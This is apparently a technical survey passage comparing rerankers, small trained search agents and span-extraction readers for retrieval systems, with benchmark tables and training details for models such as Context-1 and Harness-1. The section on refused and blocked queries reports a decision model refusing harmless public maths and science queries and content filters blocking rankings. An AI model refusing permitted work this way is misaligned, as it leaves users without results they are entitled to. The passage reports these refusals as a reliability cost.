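A reranker that scores well on one benchmark can make search results worse on other documents. MiniLM-L6, with 22.7 million parameters, scores 0.701 on TREC DL, about the same as Qwen3 Reranker, a model 360 times its size. But MiniLM-L6 was trained on MS MARCO, the source of TREC DL's passages. Its mean score over all six families is 0.422, no better than the first stage's 0.426 without reranking. On the German documents, it lowers the score from 0.507 to 0.289.

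Training on the right data can also make a small reranker more accurate than a larger one. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026) compared rerankers for medical procedures. Training on such procedures raised the nDCG@3 of its best model, a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters, from 0.915 to 0.961. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Reranker, with an optimised prompt but no extra training, scored about 0.935.

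Gruber's comparison can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training. Perplexity Decider has 26.1 billion parameters, three times as many as the open dedicated rerankers, and the commercial ones have unknown sizes. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, therefore compared models built on the same base. They took six of Alibaba's open Qwen models and tested each in three versions: as released, after training as a decision model, and after training as a reranker. All of them reranked the top 100 BM25 results on ten TREC DL and BEIR collections, with this average nDCG@10:

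| Base model | As released | Best decision model | Dedicated reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.524 | 0.499 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.531 | 0.538 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.564 | 0.601 | 0.596 |

BM25 alone scored 0.432. The dedicated reranker outscores the language model by 0.05 to 0.29 at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, and the two tie at 27 billion. The reranker's lead also holds on three collections that none of the models had trained on. Up to 9 billion parameters, a model given decision training scores almost no higher than the released model does when asked whether a passage answers the query.

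Reranker training can make up for a 45-fold difference in size. The 0.6-billion-parameter reranker scores 0.561, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter model without reranker training. Dinzinger and colleagues trained the larger model as a reranker themselves, using 100,000 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 15 hard negatives. This raised its score by only 0.032, probably because the base model could already judge relevance well.

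It is less clear why decision training starts to help at 27 billion parameters. Kev-27B, the best decision model at that size, had all of its weights trained and used longer training inputs than its smaller versions, which got a lighter form of training. Clef, Cloudflare's decision model on the same base, scored only 0.548, lower than the untrained model, so size alone is not enough for decision training to help.

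These results are compatible with Gruber's. Perplexity's training may be better than that of the open decision models, and none of the ten collections requires the kind of reasoning that BRIGHT does. Gruber found the 9.65-billion-parameter StartLux level with Qwen3 Reranker overall and ahead of it on BRIGHT, by 0.246 to 0.204; the two are similar in size but have different base models. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found two decision models ahead of three cross-encoders on average over eight BEIR collections, but didn't control for size. Li and Xie (2026) ran 21 open models on 11 benchmarks in *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?* and found that the winner depends on the workload. They recommend tuning an existing reranker before replacing it.

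General models without reranker training need to be fairly large to be useful rerankers. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models as listwise rerankers on queries from people who only vaguely remember what they are looking for. The measure was reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. Before reranking, BM25's results averaged 0.304 on 100 queries. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma lowered that to 0.087, and the 4-billion version left it about the same at 0.310. The 12- and 27-billion versions raised it to 0.483 and 0.510.

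### When the order of the candidates matters

The order in which a listwise reranker receives its candidates can affect how it ranks them. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the BM25 results before reranking, GPT-3.5's score on TREC DL 2019 fell from 0.658 to 0.252, half of what BM25 scores without reranking.

Some decision models have the same weakness with multiple choice. Gruber shuffled the candidates on SciFact, a set of scientific claims where BM25 alone scores 0.679:

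| Model, multiple choice | First-stage order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

Part of Perplexity's good result with multiple choice comes from BM25, which had already ranked most of the relevant passages near the top. Across all 35 sets, shuffling the candidates lowered version 1.3's mean score from 0.538 to 0.520. Yes/no questions don't depend on the initial order because each prompt contains only one candidate.

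This dependence does no harm in an ordinary search system, because the first stage already sorts its results. It becomes a risk when software pools passages from several searches without merging their rankings, and yes/no questions are safer in that case.

Passages with tied scores can also stay in the order the first-stage retriever gave them. GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities so coarsely that 100 candidates typically get only four or five different scores. On SciFact, its top ten was identical to BM25's for about a third of the queries.

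Drex Max v1.1 has another problem with multiple choice that seems related to long requests. It beat BM25 by 0.112 on the shortest quarter of requests but trailed it by 0.085 on the longest quarter. Switching to yes/no questions raised its mean from 0.455 to 0.534. At the time, it was the top decision model on the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, a public leaderboard for general decisions. That index contains no ranking task, so teams choosing a reranker should test each model on their own documents with both multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The exact wording of the question seems to matter less. Five other prompts that Gruber tried with two Perplexity models changed the score by about 0.01 or less.

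### Documents that are too long

Clause 14 of the Harlow contract is on page nine. A reranker that receives the whole contract but processes only the first two pages misses that clause, so it may rank the contract lower.

Gruber measured this effect on German documents with a median length of 8,390 tokens, where the answer can be anywhere in the text. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters produced the initial ranking, which scored 0.550. When the rerankers received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, all 31 made this ranking worse. With 8,192 tokens, 23 of them improved it significantly. Voyage Rerank 2.5 rose from 0.454 to 0.664, a far larger change than the difference between any two good rerankers.

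A reranker may also cut off the end of a long document without warning. Cohere's documentation gives two conflicting accounts of how Rerank 3.5 handles long documents, so Gruber put a sentence with the answer at different places in a text of about 7,000 tokens. With the sentence near the start, the model gave the document a relevance score of 0.85. With the sentence more than 5,000 tokens in, the score was 0.02, the same as for the document without the sentence. Cohere's two Rerank 4 models found the sentence in every position. Splitting documents into passages before indexing avoids the problem.

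### Refused and blocked queries

Some decision models don't answer every query. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of queries overall and 18% on one set of maths and science questions, although all the test data are public and harmless. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of queries to Gemini Decision 1 overall, and 39% on one set of long German documents, because of words in the candidate passages. One German forum page appeared in 61 blocked queries.

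With multiple choice, a single passage that triggers a content filter blocks the whole ranking. Gruber scored these queries as 0, which gave Gemini Decision 1 a mean of 0.497. The mean rises to 0.530 when software resends a blocked query as yes/no questions and puts only the blocked passages last. An archive of contracts probably triggers such filters less often than a web forum, but an archive of medical or police records may do so regularly. No dedicated reranker refused a query, although a few requests failed because they were too large or the service was overloaded.

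### How many passages to pass on

A ranking doesn't tell the software where to stop. If the probabilities are accurate, it can keep the number of passages with the highest expected F1, which balances finding every relevant passage against including irrelevant ones. For the top k passages, a simple approximation is:

expected F1 ≈ 2 × (sum of the probabilities of the top k) / (k + sum of all probabilities)

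Suppose five passages have probabilities of relevance of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Keeping only the top passage gives an expected F1 of 1.8 / 3 = 0.60, keeping two gives 3.2 / 4 = 0.80, and keeping three gives 3.6 / 5 = 0.72, so the software would keep two. Zhuang and colleagues found that choosing the cut-off by expected F1 works better than always keeping ten passages and as well as a threshold tuned on TREC DL 2019.

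Accurate probabilities are the main selling point of decision models, but their accuracy depends on the question asked. Dinzinger and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of relevant passages. For TypeSafe's Jev, the error was 0.075 when they asked whether a passage answers the query and 0.224 when they used a looser definition of relevance, while the ranking barely changed. The looser definition is also valid, but the human labels used the stricter one.

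Good calibration doesn't make up for poor ranking. Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5. At 4 billion parameters, the decision model was better calibrated but ranked passages less well, and its F1 was 0.426, compared with 0.510 for the dedicated reranker. At 27 billion, the two ranked passages equally well, and the better-calibrated decision model had the higher F1, at 0.572 compared with 0.483.

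### Against frontier models that write a ranking

Gruber did not test any frontier model that writes out a ranking. Gruber tested GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest tier, only as a decision model.

Purpose-built models have caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023. On seven collections where both models reranked the same BM25 candidates, GPT-4 averaged 0.616 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Reranker averaged 0.615, based on scores listed by Dinzinger and colleagues. On the eight BEIR sets from Sun and colleagues' RankGPT study, Cohere Rerank 4 Pro scored 0.547 in Gruber's test, slightly more than GPT-4's 0.537. GPT-4 might have scored a little higher on BEIR if Sun and colleagues hadn't, to save money, given it only the 30 passages that GPT-3.5 ranked highest.

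MongoDB, which has an interest in the result, compared its own Voyage rerankers with 2025 frontier models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Case Against LLMs as Rerankers* (2025). The test used 13 datasets from fields such as law, finance and medicine, and the language models ranked passages in windows of 20, as in RankGPT. Averaged over three first-stage retrieval methods, Voyage's rerank-2.5 scored 12.6% higher than GPT-5 and 13.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was also 9 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36 times as fast as GPT-5 and 48 times as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

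The size of that lead is doubtful. MongoDB also reports a lead of 14.8% over the open model Qwen 3 32B, but its more detailed figures suggest about 5%. When reranking results from a strong embedding model, rerank-2.5 scored 0.843 and Qwen 3 32B about 0.80. With two weaker first-stage retrievers, rerank-2.5 raised the score by 36.7% on average and Qwen by 29.8%, which again puts them about 5% apart. If the lead over GPT-5 is overstated in the same way, it may be only a few per cent.

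The first-stage search affects whether reranking with a general model helps. The strong embedding model scored 0.816 without reranking. Reranking with Qwen 3 32B lowered that to 0.806 with ten candidates and 0.800 with 200, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered it to 0.795 and 0.760. Both models improved the results a lot after weaker searches. Gemini 2.0 Flash could also take all 100 candidates at once, but its rankings were much better with windows of 20.

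*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also found that a small model reranked better than a language model, in a test with 93 queries. The score was 0.454 without reranking and 0.496 with a MiniLM cross-encoder. It fell to 0.405 with a language model ranking in windows of ten, and to 0.354 with windows of five. The test set mixes BEIR queries with question-answering prompts, and according to the study, this mix suits older cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, such as MiniLM.

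The newest test suggests the opposite. *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) compared rerankers on nine collections, including questions that need several Wikipedia articles and questions about long stories or past conversations. Every system received the same 50 candidates from a strong embedding model.

| Reranker | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing a ranking | 0.849 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing a ranking | 0.836 |
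| Re3Rank, 4 billion | 0.822 |
| Re3Rank, 0.6 billion | 0.797 |
| QRRanker, 4 billion | 0.791 |
| ReasonRank, 32 billion | 0.783 |
| First stage only | 0.703 |

The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the best small model is 0.027. The gap is much larger for Qwen3 Reranker, an ordinary pointwise reranker, which scored 0.08 to 0.09 below Re3Rank at each size. Yan and colleagues built Re3Rank, so they had no reason to favour the GPT models. If anything, the test favours Re3Rank, because they trained it on questions from two of the nine collections.

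Re3Rank gets this close by reasoning before it ranks. One copy of the model reads the question and all the candidates and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A second copy reads the question, the candidates and the reasoning. When a language model processes a new word, it gives weights, called attention, to the earlier text. Each candidate's score is the share of attention it gets from the words of the reasoning. Yan and colleagues measure this in two of the model's several hundred or more attention heads, the parts that compute these weights.

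The second version of the Harlow question shows why this could help. Clause 14 refers to a framework agreement that the question doesn't mention. If both documents are among the candidates, the model can name the agreement in its reasoning, and those words then direct its attention to the right document. A pointwise reranker scores the agreement against the original question alone, so it can't make this connection.

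Reasoning doesn't always help, however. *The Overthinking Predicament* found that rerankers that answered directly did better on BRIGHT and BEIR than those that wrote out their reasoning. Unlike most of these models, Re3Rank doesn't have to turn its reasoning into a written list.

GPT-6 Luna's result is perhaps the most important one for a buyer. Luna is only 0.013 behind GPT-6.1 Sol, and it costs $0.94 per 1,000 queries, before output, to read about 9,400 tokens per query, the average prompt length in Re3Rank's training data. That is close to Perplexity Decider's average cost in Gruber's test. Luna did far worse as a decision model in that test, with refusals and coarse probabilities, so how a buyer prompts a general model may matter as much as which model they choose.

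The remaining drawback is that the two GPT models took 5 to 11 seconds per question, and the time an employee spent waiting would cost far more than the tokens. An agent that searches repeatedly would have this delay at every search. For such agents, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) found that small cross-encoders provide most of the accuracy gain of listwise reranking.

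## Can a small search agent replace a frontier model in multi-step search?

Running a search loop takes more planning than ordering passages. In the second version of the Harlow question, the agent has to work out that it needs the framework agreement as well as the contract. Frontier models do this well, but every step is another request to an expensive model. Several companies have therefore trained models with 4 to 35 billion parameters to run the loop instead. On the kinds of search they were trained for, the best of these find about as much as the frontier models of early 2026. They often do worse on other kinds of question, and some published comparisons put the frontier models at a disadvantage.

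Chroma's Context-1, a model with 20 billion parameters from March 2026, is a good case to study because Chroma explains its training in detail.

### Searching with limited space

Context-1 has four tools, for searching, matching exact text, opening a document and deleting passages from its input. In Chroma's tests, that input could hold 24,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 words. A small input keeps each request cheap and limits what Chroma calls context rot, the tendency of models to become less accurate as irrelevant text builds up in their input.

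After every turn, the software shows the agent how many tokens it has used. During training, the software also suggested deleting passages or finishing once the total passed a threshold. On the Harlow question, the agent might delete a dozen other suppliers' termination clauses to make room for the framework agreement. The agent may not be able to recover a passage it deletes by mistake, because later searches exclude passages it has already seen. Training raised the accuracy of deletions from 82.4% to 94.1%.

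### Copying larger models

Chroma generated more than 8,000 multi-step tasks for training. For the web tasks, an agent started from a random Wikipedia title, collected pages with unusual facts and wrote clues that only hinted at those facts. One task asks for the inauguration date of a "sacred structure in a western European capital", completed in the year an English shipyard launched a certain Belgian ocean liner. The answer is 20 September 1878, for the Great Synagogue in Brussels. A language model then copied the words in each page that supported a clue, and software checked that those words were on the page. People agreed with the model's judgements more than 80% of the time, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

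In the first stage of training, larger models such as Kimi K2.5 searched with the same tools, and the open model gpt-oss-20b learned to copy their actions at each turn. Chroma kept runs in which the larger model found more than half of the relevant passages and returned more than 40% of them. If several runs on the same question did well, it kept only one, so that easy questions wouldn't dominate. It also kept some weaker runs, since even a failed search can contain sensible queries. But it removed runs in which the larger model found the right passages and then left them out of its results, because the small model would have learned to do the same.

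### Eight attempts at every question

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own searches. At each training step, Chroma had the model attempt each of 128 questions eight times. The attempts differed because the model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt got a score, called a reward, which the training software compared with the scores of the other seven attempts at the same question.

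Suppose two of eight attempts at the Harlow question find the framework agreement and get a reward of 2.0, while the other six stop at the contract and get 0.4. The average reward is 0.8. Training makes the choices in the two good attempts more likely, because their rewards are 1.2 above the average, and the choices in the other six less likely, because their rewards are 0.4 below it. Comparing attempts at the same question keeps a good search from being scored low just because the question is hard. Chroma dropped groups in which all eight rewards were equal, because the model can't learn anything from comparing them. The model stopped improving after about 230 steps, or about 235,000 attempts.

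Chroma used an algorithm called CISPO to update the model based on these comparisons. Some other algorithms ignore any token whose probability has already shifted a lot, which may include rare but important ones, such as the decision to delete a passage. CISPO limits the influence of such tokens without ignoring them, and Chroma calls it critical for keeping the model's behaviour varied. But T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) describes a search agent with 35 billion parameters for which CISPO was unstable, and in some configurations the model wrote tool calls with invalid syntax. T-Tech got better results with another algorithm, GSPO.

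### What earns a reward

The main part of Context-1's reward is F-beta, a version of F1 that can give recall more weight than precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. Chroma started with β = 4, which weights recall 16 times as heavily as precision, and gradually lowered it to 2, which weights recall four times as heavily.

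Suppose the notice period depends on the contract, the framework agreement and two amendments. One attempt returns 20 documents, including these four. Another returns three, all relevant.

| Attempt | Precision | Recall | F-beta, β = 4 | F-beta, β = 2 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: 20 documents, 4 relevant | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Narrow: 3 documents, all relevant | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

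The broad attempt does better early in training and the narrow one does better later, so the model first learns to find everything and then to be selective. Even at the end, recall counts for more than precision, because the model that writes the answer can ignore an irrelevant document but can't use one it never receives.

The reward also includes trajectory recall, so the agent gets credit even for relevant documents it found and later deleted. Without this credit, the model can learn to stop after one or two broad searches. A passage that contains the answer itself earns a bonus of 1.0, as much as a perfect F-beta score. The reward penalizes deleting passages in many small calls instead of a few large ones, and it also penalizes searches longer than 64 turns.

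T-Tech rewarded recall alone. When it tried rewarding precision or F1, its agent learned to search less and finish early, which kept precision high but missed documents. Recall alone probably works for T-Search because the agent can return at most ten passages, so it can't raise its score by returning everything it finds. Context-1 can return more, and giving precision some weight in the reward discourages it from adding irrelevant results.

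### What the model learned

Together, the two stages improved Context-1 on all of Chroma's measures:

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | Context-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer found | 0.541 | 0.798 |
| Trajectory recall | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Recall of the returned documents | 0.361 | 0.641 |
| F1 of the returned documents | 0.307 | 0.487 |

The original model found 64% of the relevant documents but returned only 36%, dropping almost half of those it had found. Context-1 finds somewhat more and returns 87% of those it finds. Much of the gain therefore comes from recognising the relevant documents, and less from finding them.

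Context-1 also averages 2.56 tool calls per turn, up from 1.52, and takes 5.2 turns per search instead of 6.7. It makes about 13 calls per search instead of 10, but sends fewer requests, which saves money.

Chroma doesn't report how much each stage contributed, but T-Tech does for T-Search. T-Search's average recall@10 on seven benchmarks was 41.5% before training, 49.0% after imitation and 56.0% after reinforcement learning. Searches per question also rose during reinforcement learning, from about 15 to about 26.

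### One run and four runs

The table shows the share of questions for which each agent's results included the answer. Finance and web are Chroma's own tests, with the easiest questions removed. Seal-0 has 111 questions that its designers revised until several models failed them repeatedly.

| Agent | Finance | Web | BrowseComp-Plus | Seal-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
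| Context-1, one run | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Context-1, four merged runs | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

A single run of Context-1 matches Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4. On Seal-0 it scores far lower than GPT-5.4, at 0.32 compared with 0.56. The difference is about 27 questions, which is too large to be due to chance. Some Seal-0 labels are incomplete, so an agent can find a correct page and get no credit. This lowers the scores, but it should affect all the agents.

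Merging four runs works much better than using one. Chroma combines the four lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document 1 / (k + rank) points for each list it appears in, where k is a constant, usually 60. This moves documents that several runs found to the top. However, the runs tend to fail on the same questions. If they failed independently, at least one of the four would find the answer to 98% of the finance questions, but the merged list contains it for only 82%.

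The frontier models had only one run each, and they would probably gain from merging several runs too. Chroma argues that four runs of Context-1 still cost less than one run of a larger model. Its *Context-1* product page describes the model as 10 times as fast as frontier models and 25 times cheaper. On those figures, four parallel runs would cost about a sixth as much as one frontier run, so the comparison is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget, but it is weaker evidence of which model searches better.

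*Your RAG stack has about a year left* reports that SID-1, a search agent with 14 billion parameters from the research company SID, beat GPT-5.1 in recall by 0.84 to 0.78. But a chart from SID, reproduced by the database company turbopuffer, shows SID-1 in the lead when four runs are merged and about level with GPT-5.1 on a single run.

### A token budget that suits the small model

Chroma also gave the frontier models Context-1's conditions: an input of 24,000 tokens and a tool for deleting passages. Context-1 had trained for exactly this, and the others had not. Chroma then reran three of them with 200,000 tokens and no deletion tool:

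| Model | Input limit | Finance | Web | BrowseComp-Plus | Seal-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24,000 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 200,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24,000 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200,000 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24,000 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

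In 27 comparisons across Chroma's nine retrieval tests, the larger limit raised the score in 19, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in one. Chroma suggests that a model stops too early if the software keeps prompting it to delete passages or finish.

With more space, Opus 4.5 beats four merged runs of Context-1 on finance and, by a wide margin, on Seal-0, but it still trails them on BrowseComp-Plus. Chroma didn't rerun GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 this way. Their scores would probably have risen too, so the earlier table likely understates the gap between them and Context-1.

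A tight context limit can be reasonable for someone who wants the cheapest acceptable search. At the current Claude Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens, ten 24,000-token requests cost a total of $0.96 before output and caching, while ten 100,000-token requests cost $4.00. But anyone choosing between two agents should test each with the settings it works best with, and compare their costs as well as their scores.

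### Leaving the bookkeeping to software

Context-1 has to remember which documents it has seen, which ones matter and what is still missing. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary software can do this more reliably than a model. Four of them had also worked on Context-1. The team started from the same base model, gpt-oss-20b, and built a more elaborate harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and prepares its input.

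The harness keeps a list of up to 30 documents for the final result, which the model edits and tags by importance. The first search fills it with the top eight results, so the model starts with a list to improve. The harness shows the four sentences from each search result that best match the query and stores the full text. It also lists names and dates that occur in several documents. For the Harlow question, it could show that both the contract and the framework agreement mention Harlow Packaging. The model can also write down a claim and have another language model check it against the stored documents.

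Harness-1 needed less training data than Context-1. It was trained first to imitate 899 runs by GPT-5.4, and then by reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions about US company filings. The reward again included F-beta, with β held at 2, and added a small bonus for using a variety of tools. Without that bonus, the model reverted to issuing one search after another and often left relevant documents it had found out of its final list. Its recall levelled off at about 0.53 instead of 0.60.

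Jiang and colleagues compared the agents on eight benchmarks. The scores below are the recall of the final list, a stricter measure than whether the list contains the answer.

| Agent | Finance | BrowseComp-Plus | Seal-0 | FRAMES | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0.262 |
| Context-1 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.452 | 0.443 | 0.555 | 0.815 | 0.709 |
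| Harness-1 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.589 | 0.619 | 0.636 | 0.814 | 0.764 |

Harness-1, with 20 billion parameters, scores slightly higher on average than GPT-5.4 and not far below Opus 4.6. Its lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the four benchmarks that resemble its training data, where it averages 0.71 to GPT-5.4's 0.65. On the other four, which include Seal-0 and the Wikipedia questions of FRAMES, it averages 0.75 to GPT-5.4's 0.77. Jiang and colleagues stress that Harness-1 gains more on these unfamiliar benchmarks, but they are comparing it with other small agents, chiefly Context-1.

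The frontier models also had to use Context-1's simpler harness. In a separate test on three benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with different software:

| Software around GPT-5.4 | Recall |
|---|---|
| Bare search loop | 0.511 |
| Context-1's harness | 0.807 |
| Harness-1's harness | 0.849 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.042 higher with Harness-1's harness than with Context-1's, a gain twice the size of Harness-1's lead over it in the main comparison. If the gain is similar on all eight benchmarks, GPT-5.4 would be ahead with the same harness. That isn't certain, because this test was probably easier. GPT-5.4's scores in it are too high to have come from the same questions as the main results.

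The harness seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Moving GPT-5.4 from the bare loop to Context-1's harness raised its recall by 0.296, far more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and any of the trained agents. A team that is unhappy with its search agent should therefore try a better harness before it trains or buys a new model. Harness-1 also depends on its harness, and its recall on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 0.584 to 0.513 when Jiang and colleagues turned off all the special features.

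### Four billion parameters and one handbook

The smallest model, trained by Castform, has 4 billion parameters. In August 2026, Neon claimed it matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs $0.03 per search, at about a hundredth of the price.

Castform trained the model to search GitLab's public company handbook. A language model read the handbook's pages and wrote the questions, such as whether a supplier needs approval to name GitLab as a customer. It wrote each harder question from two pages, one of which refers to the other, so that answering requires both. The Harlow question with the framework agreement has the same structure.

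Neon outlines a three-part reward that checks whether the model retrieved the right source, cited the right passage and reached the right answer. In *Train Custom Agentic Retrieval Models with Synthetic Data on Neon*, a talk published by Databricks, Castform co-founder Ying Hang Seah adds two more parts, one for the format of the answer and one for efficiency, so that the model stops searching once it has the answer.

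In the talk, Seah compares a 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.4 on "maybe like 100 to 200" handbook questions. The small model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and also beat the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and nano. With 150 questions and 80% answered correctly, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a slight lead is weak evidence that the small model is better. The talk's summary describes the model as 54 times faster and 54 times cheaper than a frontier model, but in the single example Seah took those figures from, it was 54 times cheaper and only three times as fast.

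Neon's announcement leaves out much of what a buyer would need to judge the newer claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, including the number of test questions, the weight of each part of the reward, and any result on a public benchmark such as BrowseComp-Plus.

The scoring also favours the small model. The comparison uses average reward, which the small model was trained to increase. During training, it had thousands of chances to learn what earns points for citations, while GPT-5.6 Sol had none. A frontier model could therefore give the right answer and still score lower.

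The result still has some use despite these problems. In *How a 4B Model Beat GPT at Agentic Retrieval*, Seah claims a win only for "in-domain retrieval", which is all a company needs to search its own handbook. Many handbook questions also take only one or two searches, so a small model could plausibly handle them. The test provides little evidence about long searches or about using the model on another company's documents.

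### Searching code

Small agents can also do well at searching code. In *Training a Specialist Code Search Agent with turbopuffer* (2026), Applied Compute trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 9,000 open-source projects. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

For one task, the agent had to find the right project among up to 1,000 and answer a detailed question about it, such as the order in which a program compresses and encrypts its backups. The score combined correctness with how well the cited code supported the answer. When the agent had a search index, training raised its score by 57%, and it beat all the frontier models tested, which are not named in the text.

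The other task was to find every project, among up to 100, that uses a certain design pattern. The reward is the number of correct projects returned, divided by the total number returned or the number that use the pattern, whichever is larger. If five projects use the pattern and the agent returns three, all correct, it gets 3/5. If it returns ten, including all five, it gets 5/10. Training roughly tripled the model's score, but it still scored below the frontier models.

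On both tasks, the trained model cost 10 to 100 times less than most of the frontier models and was 2 to 10 times as fast. It seems to be a good replacement for finding one specific thing, but a weaker one for finding everything that fits an abstract description. Chroma didn't train or test Context-1 on the second kind of search.

### Newer frontier models

The frontier models in most of these tests are out of date. The most recent comparison comes from Mixedbread's *Introducing Toast 1*, which announces a search agent of undisclosed size. According to Mixedbread, Toast 1 matches or approaches the best results of frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on BrowseComp-Plus, LongSeal and the financial test OfficeQA Pro. It costs $0.016 to $0.023 per query, and agents of similar quality cost 7 to 11 times as much. It typically takes eight seconds, while the frontier models took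 between 20 seconds and four minutes.

Mixedbread also reports a result that involves Claude Fable 5, on the 90 questions of OfficeQA Pro V2:

| System | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Toast 1 doing the searches | 70% | about $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Databricks' Genie | 60% | about $4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, without Toast 1 | 33% | – |

The first two systems use different models to write the answer and different software around them. Either difference could account for the ten-point gap, so the result doesn't show whether Toast 1 or Fable 5 searches better. With 90 questions, part of the gap could also be chance.

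No published test appears to compare a small search agent with any GPT-6 model, or with Claude Fable 5.1 or 5.2. Mistral AI argues that search tools need no special training, because retrieval improves whenever the general model using them does. If so, each new frontier model could reopen a gap that a trained agent had closed. The agent's owner can repeat the training on a newer open model, but has to pay for it again.

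Trained agents may face stronger competition from cheap general models than from frontier models. Toast 1 costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.72 per million output tokens at its introductory price. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 and $0.50, and neither needs training on a company's documents. None of the comparisons above include them. If one of them searches nearly as well in a good harness, the remaining reasons to use a trained agent would be its speed, its accuracy on one company's documents, or its ability to run on hardware the company controls.

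## Does reading the answer out of the right passage need a large model?

A small model can usually read out a fact that a passage states plainly. Larger models do better when the answer is spread across several pages, depends on a rule elsewhere in the document, or must be read from a poor scan.

The reader can mark the words that answer the question, fill in a fixed set of fields, or write an answer based on several passages.

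### Marking the words

A span-marking model marks the answer in the text rather than writing it. GLiNER, a family of such models, takes a text and short descriptions of what to find, such as "notice period". According to *Just Pass Twice* (2026), GLiNER's encoder processes the text in both directions and compares spans with the descriptions in a shared vector space. Encoders of this kind usually have fewer than 1 billion parameters.

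Clause 14 of the Harlow contract reads "Either party may terminate this agreement by giving ninety days' notice in writing". Those 13 words contain 55 candidate spans of up to five words. The model might score "ninety days'" at 0.94 for "notice period" and "in writing" at 0.03. The software returns every span that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5.

The model scores the spans in parallel. *Decoding Text Spans for Efficient and Accurate Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) contrasts this with generative models, which write more slowly, one token at a time. Because the software copies the words from their position in the text, it can't misquote a number, but it also can't turn "ninety" into 90 or add two periods together.

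If the clause gives Harlow 90 days and the customer 30, the model has to mark the periods and also link each one to a party, a task called relation extraction. GLiNER2 can do both, according to *GLiNER Guard* (2026). Linking seems to be harder than marking for small models. In *Agents-K1* (2026), a generative model about an eighth the size of Qwen3-32B nearly matched it on extraction overall, with an F1 of 0.565 against 0.575, but trailed by 16 points on one of the two relation datasets.

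Training a small model on the exact task can help a lot. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that tuned models with under 1 billion parameters rival frontier models on relation extraction. One of them, with 360 million parameters, takes about 120 milliseconds per extraction on an ordinary processor. The frontier models got no examples in their prompts, so part of the result comes from the small models' training on the task.

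### Filling in fields

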